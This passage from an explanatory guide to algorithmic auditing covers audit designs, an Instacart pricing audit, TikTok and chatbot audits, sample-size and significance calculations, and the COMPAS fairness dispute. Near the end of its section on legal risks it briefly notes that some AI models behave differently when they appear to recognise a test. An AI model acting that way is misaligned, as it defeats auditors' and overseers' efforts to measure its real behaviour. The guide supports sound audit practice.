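The power test also has no pass mark, so two auditors could agree on who controls a system and disagree about whether that is acceptable. An auditor can turn parts of the test into ordinary hypotheses, such as that people who appeal get an answer from a human within 30 days. The rest is better suited to a public debate about whether to use the system at all, which an auditor can inform but not settle. Much of the evidence is in contracts and internal records, so an outsider with black-box access could answer little of the test.

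The same problem could affect the invented screener. Suppose its maker trained it to predict the ratings that managers gave past employees. If those managers underrated people from group B, the screener could learn to look for qualities the managers happened to like. It might still advance equivalent résumés at equal rates, whichever group the names suggested. The auditor therefore asks the maker what the screener predicts, and states in the plan that the test covers the effect of an applicant's group, not whether the screener picks people who are good at the job.

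## Designing the test and collecting the data

The auditor of the résumé screener has a hypothesis and a standard, and now needs a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong. A good test leaves only one plausible explanation for any difference in the results, and provides enough data to tell that difference from chance.

### Five ways to collect evidence

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs in 2014, and Head and Metaxa still teach the same five.

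In a code review, auditors read the program. This works well for narrow questions, such as whether pymetrics' models used race or sex as an input. It works less well for predicting how a complicated system will treat people, because nobody writes a line of code telling the software to reject applicants who are not white. Harm usually comes from the code and its data together, so code that is harmless with one dataset can be biased with another. Publishing code also helps people who want to abuse the system. In 2014 Reddit disclosed most of its ranking code but withheld a part that protected its voting system from spammers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has suggested depositing code with trusted experts instead. Sandvig and colleagues like the idea but doubt that it would reveal much, because the experts would still have trouble interpreting the code.

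Auditors can also survey a system's users. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), TikTok users said the app keeps recommending similar videos after they press "Not Interested". A survey doesn't interfere with the platform, but people misremember and don't always answer truthfully. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% on questions where one answer makes people look better, such as whether they voted. Screenshots or a browser extension that records what users see can solve the memory problem. These records can't show why the platform recommended something, because a TikTok user who keeps seeing diet videos may also keep watching them. The sample must also include enough people who might be harmed, and they may not want to discuss their health or income.

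Scraping means using a script to request many pages or search results and save them. A journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses this way and counted 76,897 film genres, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Scraping is cheap and suits information that anyone can see. But the script doesn't behave like a customer, so it misses anything a site shows only to people with a particular history. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treats audits through an API as a separate method. An API is an interface that lets programs send requests directly to a service, and the company decides what the API makes available.

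Sock puppets are programs that pose as users. An auditor can give each one an age, a location and a history, much as the housing studies gave testers a matching story. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with sock puppets for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. According to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, the team started 21 new accounts a week from April 30 to November 11, 2024, gave them ages between 22 and 24, and used software to set their phones' locations to states such as New York and Texas. That rate would give almost 600 accounts, so many of them probably produced no usable experiment. The finding is the title of an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025).

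Sock puppets let auditors study subjects that people dislike discussing, such as HIV status or poverty. But real people don't follow a script when they watch videos, so a puppet's feed may not resemble anyone's. The results can also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the app reproduce poorly and that their findings stay valid only for a short time.

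In a crowdsourced audit, paid workers or volunteers replace the puppets, carrying out set tasks and sending the auditor the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because a company can more easily object to a program posing as a person than to real people following instructions. However, crowdsourcing costs more per observation, and people make mistakes.

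### A crowdsourced audit of Instacart

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how three American organisations recruited 437 volunteers in September 2025 to find out whether the grocery service Instacart charged people different prices for the same food. Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts, then took screenshots without buying anything.

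Because everyone shopped at once, price changes during the day could not explain a difference. Most tests used in-store pickup to rule out delivery costs. To check whether location mattered, the organisers repeated the test with people together in one room in Washington, D.C., and the results looked the same.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The auditors then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw the higher prices, and none did. This fits the company's description of its pricing software, in which shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

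The audit does not rule out personalised prices. Only 193 submissions, across five stores, were complete enough to use, and the auditors had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, so they could have missed a small effect. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, since many were Consumer Reports members and all could manage a video call while shopping. This hardly affects the main finding, because a few people seeing different prices at the same time is enough to prove that prices differed.

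The estimate that the practice could cost a family $1,200 a year is much weaker. That is about 7% of what Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries, and 7% was roughly the average gap in the price of a whole basket. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket and its neighbours always got the cheapest. If the software assigns prices at random, much of the difference should even out over a year. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) reports that Instacart announced the end of the experiments on December 22.

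### Isolating a cause

The Instacart auditors mainly wanted to know whether prices varied, so every participant could do the same thing. An auditor who suspects a particular cause has to change only that and keep everything else the same. Auditors usually do this with paired inputs, such as the same résumé under two names, or the same medical question with the asker's age given as 25 in one version and 60 in the other.

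Pairs can still differ in ways the auditor did not intend. For example, a name can suggest age and social class as well as race. Auditors should use many names for each group so that one unusual name cannot determine the result.

When a system will not accept the same input twice, auditors can assign the attribute at random instead. Suppose the screener's application site rejects near-identical applications. The auditor writes a large set of different résumés and randomly gives half of them group A names and the rest group B names. Some résumés will be better than others, but random assignment will spread the good ones across both groups.

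The auditor also submits the résumés in random order. If all the group A résumés went in on Monday and all the group B ones on Thursday, and the vendor updated the software on Wednesday, the effect of the update would look like discrimination.

Auditors need to take similar care with location and history when a system personalises its output. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used computers physically in the country, on public networks, with the browser set to Kyrgyz. The researchers ran each sock puppet in its own isolated browser and discarded it after one use, so that videos from one session could not influence the next. They recorded recommendations from the home page, search results, autoplay and the sidebar separately, because a platform can behave differently in each. Faking a location with software, as the TikTok auditors did, is cheaper,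 but a platform that recognises the software may treat the account differently.

Even two identical puppet accounts will often see different videos. An auditor can measure this background variation by running some identical pairs. If accounts with the same history share 70% of their videos, then a 65% overlap between accounts with different histories is only weak evidence that history affects what they see.

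The puppets should also use the version of the product that people use. Earlier audits of TikTok mainly tested the website, although most people know it as a phone app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* developed a method for the mobile version. The paper also cautions that an auditor may detect some effect from a control like the "Not Interested" button, while users may still be right that it does far less than they expect.

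### Extra problems with language models

One run per question is rarely enough, because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one time in ten, an auditor who runs the question three times has a 73% chance of missing the error (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73). An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 29 runs.

Many APIs let auditors make a model's outputs less random by lowering a setting called temperature. This makes results easier to reproduce, but people who use the ordinary product get the more random outputs, so auditors should also test under normal settings.

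Repeated runs also cannot replace a wide range of inputs. Suppose an auditor sends 100 résumés to a language model five times each. The 500 answers contain less information than answers about 500 different résumés, because the five answers about any one résumé tend to agree. A common correction divides the number of answers by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per résumé, and ρ (rho) measures how closely answers about the same résumé agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 500 answers give about as much information as single answers about 119 résumés. An auditor with a limited budget usually learns more by testing more résumés than by repeating the same ones.

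The way auditors design their inputs can also bias the results, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The Penn lab's pilot on abortion law asked one of its questions in three wordings, which let the researchers see how much the answer depended on the phrasing. This is a good precaution if the auditor chooses the wordings in advance and reports all of them, since trying 20 versions and publishing only the worst answer would misrepresent how the system usually responds.

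Companies can change a model without changing its name or telling anyone, which is one possible explanation for the new refusals about abortion in OpenAI's models. Auditors should date each answer, record the exact version of the model, and use a fixed version if the company offers one. They can also repeat a few questions at the beginning, middle and end of data collection. If the answers shift, they should not treat all the data as coming from one system.

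The model behind an API may behave differently from the chatbot with the same name, because the chatbot may add hidden instructions, web search, safety filters and a memory of earlier conversations. In the pilot, Encarnación and Metaxa avoided this problem by typing every question into the chatbots' own websites, which limited them to 180 answers. Auditors can collect thousands through an API, but the findings may not hold for the chatbot. A practical compromise is to collect most of the data through the API, put a random sample of the same questions to the chatbot, and compare the answers.

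Asking the model why it gave an answer does not help much. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answer. If a model used to screen applicants gives lack of experience as the reason for a rejection, the auditor still has to change the applicant's name and see whether the decision changes.

### How much access is enough

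Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because they have to test the finished system. Two models can come from the same data, or the same training procedure, and still behave differently, so examining what went into a system cannot show how it behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

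Black-box tests also work better on software than on people. Testing a company's recruiters takes up their working time, and recruiters who know about the test can hide their preferences.

Cen and Alur and Casper and colleagues describe what other kinds of access add:

| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | How the system responds to chosen inputs | Causes, intentions and untested inputs |
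| Training data | Missing groups; private, illegal or copyrighted material | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developers told the model to aim for | How well it learned to do so |
| The system's structure, without the weights | How its parts fit together | How the trained parts behave |
| Weights and internal activity | Failures that ordinary questions would miss; some of what the model has learned | Why the developers made their choices |
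| Documents and internal test results | Known problems, and how the developers responded | Whether the records are complete |

Facebook's news feed shows what an auditor can learn from a training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could not have predicted its exact effect, but could have asked the company to justify the weights.

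Black-box access can prove that a failure exists but almost never that it doesn't, because nobody can try every input. This is the main argument for giving auditors more access. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also check whether that activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If no method can find a difference, the chatbot is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. If there is a difference, the auditor has to go back to testing conversations, because a chatbot can register a user's politics without pandering to them.

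While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google maintained that direct access to source code would never be the best way to verify an AI system's performance, and suggested testing inputs and outputs instead. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's position is reasonable for average performance. Cen and Alur themselves doubt that measuring selection rates under New York City's hiring law requires more than black-box access, and the screener's auditor wants to measure the same kind of rate. But outputs alone are poor evidence for a company's claim that its model *cannot* do something dangerous.

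Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors deeper access through an interface that lets them run tests on a model's internals without copying its weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version and then submit them to run on the real model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues admit that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an open research problem.

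For the most capable models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The highest might suit a model that is far more capable than its predecessors, or one whose release depends on the results. The proposal treats time separately, which is sensible because an auditor with full access for two days may learn less than one with limited access for two months. Brundage and colleagues want even the minimum to include an API with adjustable settings, such as how much effort the model puts into reasoning. They note that developers currently decide what access outsiders get.

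### How many résumés to send

To plan the size of the test, the auditor has to guess the results. In a small pilot, the screener advanced about 30% of the résumés with group A names. If it advanced 22.5% of those with group B names, the impact ratio would be 0.75, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The test should therefore be large enough to usually detect a gap of that size.

The auditor sets the tolerance for a false alarm at 5% (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of résumés needed in each group:

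*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the expected rates for groups A and B. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The arithmetic is:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.8² = 7.84
- 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.2100 + 0.1744 = 0.3844
- (0.30 − 0.225)² = 0.075² = 0.005625
- *n* = 7.84 × 0.3844 ÷ 0.005625 ≈ 536

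The auditor needs about 536 résumés per group, or 1,072 in total. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. If the screener advanced 26.25% of group B's résumés, which would halve the original gap, the auditor would need about 2,250 per group.

This calculation is for detecting *any* difference between the groups. Showing that the impact ratio is below 0.8 when the true ratio is 0.75 would take nearly 11,000 résumés per group at the same significance level and power, because the two numbers are so close. The auditor cannot send that many, so plans to report a range of plausible ratios along with the test for a difference.

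Pairing would have saved a lot of work. Suppose the site accepted duplicate résumés, and the screener advanced only the group A version in 9.75% of pairs and only the group B version in 2.25%. The gap would again be 7.5 points, but about 165 pairs would be enough to detect it, because each comparison would be between two versions of the same résumé.

If the site's usage limits allow only 800 applications, or 400 per group, the chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 points falls from 80% to about 68%. The auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if it were at least 8.6 points, meaning that the screener advanced at most about 21.4% of group B's résumés.

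The auditor could send the remaining résumés a month later, but by then the vendor may have changed the screener. It seems better to use 400 per group, state the lower statistical power in the plan, and agree in advance that finding no clear difference will not count as a pass.

### Legal risks and access to data

The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed struggled to get high-quality data that the auditee had not compromised. Auditors who collect their own data may face legal trouble. Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated access, and often false accounts. In 2014 a lawyer advised one of Sandvig's co-authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

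The risk of prosecution has since fallen because the 2020 ruling favoured discrimination research and the Supreme Court interpreted the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). But a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed an exception in the Act for audits in the public interest. They also wanted academic associations to weigh a breach of a company's terms against the benefits of the research, rather than forbid it outright. They argued that society had long let housing testers lie to landlords and waste their time, while a sock puppet wastes only a little computing power.

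That argument is good for large platforms but weaker when a person has to deal with the invented data. In 2001 a Columbia University professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study their customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. The screener's auditor should withdraw each application as soon as the software returns a decision, so that recruiters do not spend time on fictitious applicants.

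The auditor's choice of data can also affect whether a court accepts the findings. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) examine this mainly under French law in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*. An audit that checks one precise rule against real data is the easiest to use in court, but a judge may reject it if the auditor had no right to use the data, for instance résumés taken from the web without people's consent. Auditors who infer how an algorithm works from invented inputs avoid that problem, but their conclusions carry less weight as evidence. According to the paper, both kinds of auditor risk prosecution, whatever they find, unless they have permission from the law or the platform.

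The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers such a right and also requires audits of the largest platforms. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Cen and Alur see this as an advantage because researchers can investigate problems that regulators have not thought of. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The Act would not help the screener's auditor, because it does not cover an employer's hiring software.

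Auditors with lawful access to the right system may still not get a fair test. A company that knows the test inputs in advance can adjust its system to pass, and some AI models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Auditors therefore have reason to keep their exact inputs secret until they have collected the data, as the auditors of pymetrics did, and to compare the results with evidence from ordinary use.

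## Analysing the results

In the invented example, the auditor sent the screener 400 résumés with group A names and 400 with group B names. The screener advanced 120 from group A and 90 from group B. The auditor has to work out how large the gap is, whether chance could have produced it, and whether it breaches the four-fifths rule.

### What each number means

The table compares these results with those of a test one-tenth the size that happened to produce the same rates.

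| | 400 résumés per group | 40 résumés per group |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, group A | 120 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| Advanced, group B | 90 (22.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.59 to 0.95 | 0.36 to 1.58 |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.4 to 13.6 points | −11.7 to 26.7 points |
| z | 2.41 | 0.76 |
| p | 0.016 | 0.45 |

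The impact ratio is group B's rate divided by group A's, or 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75, so group B's résumés advance three-quarters as often as group A's. The difference between the rates, 7.5 percentage points, is easier to convert into a number of people. If the screener had advanced group B at group A's rate, 30 more of group B's 400 résumés would have advanced. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation for the positions where pymetrics' software had an adverse impact, and found that equal rates would have meant 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 more for Asian applicants.

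Another 800 résumés would give slightly different rates, so the auditor also reports a 95% interval. This starts from the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one test to the next:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 7.5 points. If auditors repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

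To get z, the auditor divides the difference by the standard error it would have if both groups really had the same rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 210 ÷ 800 = 26.25%, so:

z = 0.075 ÷ √(0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.41

The auditor calculates the p-value from z. If the screener treated the groups alike, about 1.6% of such tests would show a gap at least this large in either direction. That is below the 5% tolerance in the auditor's plan, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The 1.6% is not the probability that the screener is fair, because the calculation assumes from the start that it is.

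The interval for the impact ratio excludes 1 but includes 0.8. It is lopsided because auditors usually calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the screener disadvantages group B, but cannot be confident that the true ratio is below 0.8. The auditor expected this when planning the audit, because settling that question would have taken thousands of résumés.

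### When the four-fifths rule and the significance test disagree

In the smaller test the ratio is still 0.75, below the rule's threshold, but a fair screener would produce a gap that large almost half the time. If the screener had selected one more group B résumé, the ratio would have been 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, above the threshold.

Very large samples can produce the opposite disagreement, in which a gap satisfies the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant. The hypothetical 55–45 split in 10,000 of Twitter's picture pairs is an example. The two methods can disagree because the rule measures the size of a gap, while the significance test measures how easily chance could explain it.

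*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule, applied without a significance test, misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair procedures as discriminatory. If the screener truly advances 30% of each group and the auditor sends 40 résumés per group, one group's measured rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about half the time. With 400 per group, this happens about 4% of the time, but a screener that truly advances one group at 0.75 times the other's rate would still pass about 30% of the time.

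The rule comes from guidelines published in 1978 for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US regulator of job discrimination, and other federal agencies. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies will "generally", but not always, treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Even clear adverse impact is not automatically unlawful under the guidelines, because an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is valid for the job. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises work on algorithmic fairness for treating the rule as if it were the whole legal test.

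The choice of significance test can also affect the result. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes a dispute in which one side's analyst used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other's used a chi-square test and found one. (For two groups, the basic chi-square test is equivalent to the z-test above.) This can easily happen with small samples. If a screener advanced 8 of 20 people from one group and 2 of 20 from another, the chi-square test would give a p-value of about 0.03 and Fisher's test about 0.065. With 400 résumés per group, the two p-values are much closer, at 0.016 and 0.020. Fisher's test is the safer choice for small samples, and an auditor who names the test in the plan can't be accused of choosing it for its result.

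A ratio of pass rates can also hide a large gap in rejection rates when most people pass. If a screener advances 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the ratio is 0.83, but the screener rejects people from group B two and a half times as often as people from group A. Reporting the rates themselves lets readers notice this.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the commission's 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An auditor can still use four-fifths as a threshold, but would need to explain why it is reasonable.

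### Paired data

The z-test assumes that each résumé is independent of the others. If the site had accepted duplicates, the auditor could have sent 400 résumés twice, once under each kind of name, and the results might have looked like this:

| | Group B version advanced | Group B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group A version advanced | 81 | 39 |
| Group A version rejected | 9 | 271 |

The totals are the same as before, with 120 advancing from group A and 90 from group B. But in 352 pairs the screener treated both versions alike, so those pairs say nothing about which group it favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly, like coin tosses. They split 39 to 9, which gives:

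z = (39 − 9) ÷ √(39 + 9) ≈ 4.33

The p-value is below 0.0001. An auditor who ran the ordinary test, which ignores the pairing, would get 0.016 from the same data and could miss a real effect in a smaller audit. Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference to between about 4.2 and 10.8 points.

McNemar's test suits paired yes-or-no outcomes. If the screener instead scored each résumé out of 100, the auditor could use a paired t-test to test whether the average difference between the two versions' scores is zero. Head and Metaxa list this test among the options for analysing an audit.

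### Testing many things at once

With a 5% tolerance, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerance by the number of comparisons. The screener's p-value of 0.016 would fall below the corrected tolerance if the auditor had tested three attributes (0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167), but not if the auditor had tested four (0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125). Readers therefore need to know about every comparison the auditor made, including those with unremarkable results.

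Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of positions, for which Bonferroni would be very strict. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, in which the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* comparisons, the limit is 0.05 ÷ *m* for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The auditor flags every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

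| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removed most of the apparent problems for Hispanic applicants but left many for Black applicants. The positions it removed may still be unfair, because a stricter test also misses more real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, which could use them to choose individual employers to investigate. The corrected figures are better for estimating how widespread the problem is.

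### Small groups and missing data

The pymetrics data covered 1,746 positions, but fewer than half had enough information to assess the effect on Black applicants. The researchers followed the commission's guidance and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect this made them undercount the positions with an adverse impact, which is reasonable because any such positions among those left out weren't counted.

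Missing answers can distort the ratio as well as the count. If rejected applicants from group B are less willing than successful ones to state their group, the recorded success rate for group B will be too high. The auditor can check whether people who left the question blank had a different success rate from those who answered, but cannot recover the missing answers. An audit with invented résumés avoids this problem because the auditor assigns the groups.

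Small numbers also weaken a legal claim. Constangy's *woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a case in which a judge rejected a man's argument that a promotion process disadvantaged men, partly because the sample was small. The EEOC guidelines suggest getting more data by looking at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the required data and employs unusually few people from a group, the guidelines also allow agencies to infer an adverse impact from the missing records.

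### Graders that make mistakes

Audits of chatbots can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so auditors often have another language model label them. Suppose the screener replies to applicants in free text, and the auditor uses a model to sort the replies into "advanced" and "rejected". The model recognises 90% of the real advances but also mislabels 10% of the rejections as advances. The measured rates would be:

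- Group A: 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 34%
- Group B: 0.225 × 0.9 + 0.775 × 0.1 = 28%

The measured ratio is 28 ÷ 34 = 0.82, so a screener with a true ratio of 0.75 appears to pass. The grader made each kind of mistake at the same rate for both groups, but the mistakes narrowed the gap between them.

A grader that is less accurate for one group can create a gap where none exists. Suppose both groups truly advance at 30%, and the grader mislabels 10% of each group's advances as rejections. If it also mislabels 10% of group A's rejections as advances but none of group B's, group A would appear to advance at 34% and group B at 27%, a ratio of 0.79. Testing more résumés would not correct this error and would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong ratio.

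To find such errors, the auditor can have people label a random sample of replies from each group, without telling them which group each reply belongs to, and compare their labels with the model's. If the auditor knows the error rates, they can correct for them. For group B in the first example, (0.28 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.225, which is the true rate. The correction depends on estimates of the error rates, so the interval around the corrected result should be wider than before.

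### Claiming more than the data support

An auditor who sent only 40 résumés per group would find no significant difference. This wouldn't show that the screener is fair, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.58. The data would be about as consistent with a screener that advances group B at little more than a third of group A's rate as with one that advances group B at one and a half times group A's rate.

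The whole interval should lie above 0.8 to support a claim of compliance. This is a demanding standard, because even if the screener had advanced exactly 120 of 400 résumés from each group, the interval would run from 0.81 to 1.24, barely above the threshold. An auditor who presumes non-compliance, in Cen and Alur's terms, would require such evidence before passing the screener.

A sound result can also become unreliable when someone applies it too widely. The screener's auditor tested one version, with one employer's settings, on applications for customer-service jobs. A finding about that version is weak evidence about the next one. Cen and Alur note that the EU's AI Act addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system.

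Averaging over different jobs can also hide adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs, Bommasani and colleagues found an overall impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the threshold. Yet 8 of the 48 positions they tested showed adverse impact even after the correction. They compare this to an employer that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the overall rates for men and women could still match.

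People can disagree about the result of an audit even when the data is good and the analysis is careful, because they disagree about what to measure. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, defines both the impact ratio and the equal opportunity difference. To calculate the equal opportunity difference, the auditor compares how often the people in each group who deserve a favourable decision get one. In hiring, this requires knowing who would have done the job well, and employers rarely learn that about the people they reject. The paper applies such measures to software that tracks job applicants, but the best-known disagreement of this kind concerns criminal defendants.

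### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched defendants assessed before trial to court and jail records and counted people as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

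| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

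ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because it made different mistakes for Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that a medium or high score meant much the same thing for both groups, since about 60% of the people in each group who received one went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this condition predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, found that COMPAS met the closely related condition of calibration too, which requires every individual score, not just a score above a cutoff, to mean the same for both groups.

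ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 805 Black and 349 white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided each number by all defendants of that race who did not reoffend, and got 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe's measure in effect divides each number by all defendants of that race with a medium or high score. This gives 37% and 41%, which means that medium and high scores were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

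### Why both conditions cannot hold

Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group 1 reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group 2. A scoring system correctly flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group. The table shows two ways it could treat group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, with equal predictive value | Group 2, with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| High score, reoffend | 30 | 12 | 12 |
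| High score, do not reoffend | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

If a high score is equally reliable in both groups, innocent people in group 1 are four times as likely to receive one. If innocent people face the same risk in both groups, a high score becomes much less reliable in group 2. No third option satisfies both conditions, because Chouldechova shows that the quantities are tied together:

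FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

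The reasoning takes only a few lines. Call the average score of reoffenders *x* and that of non-reoffenders *y*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Rearranging gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a system that predicts perfectly, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if *p* is nearly the same for both groups or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies equally to judges who estimate risk without software.

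### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that any imperfect tool with equal predictive value would have unequal error rates in Broward County, so ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates does not show that Northpointe built the software to treat Black defendants more harshly. The errors can still do harm. Chouldechova considers the effect of giving everyone with a high score a longer sentence than everyone with a low one. With ProPublica's error rates and a sentence 12 months longer, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not (12 × 0.214).

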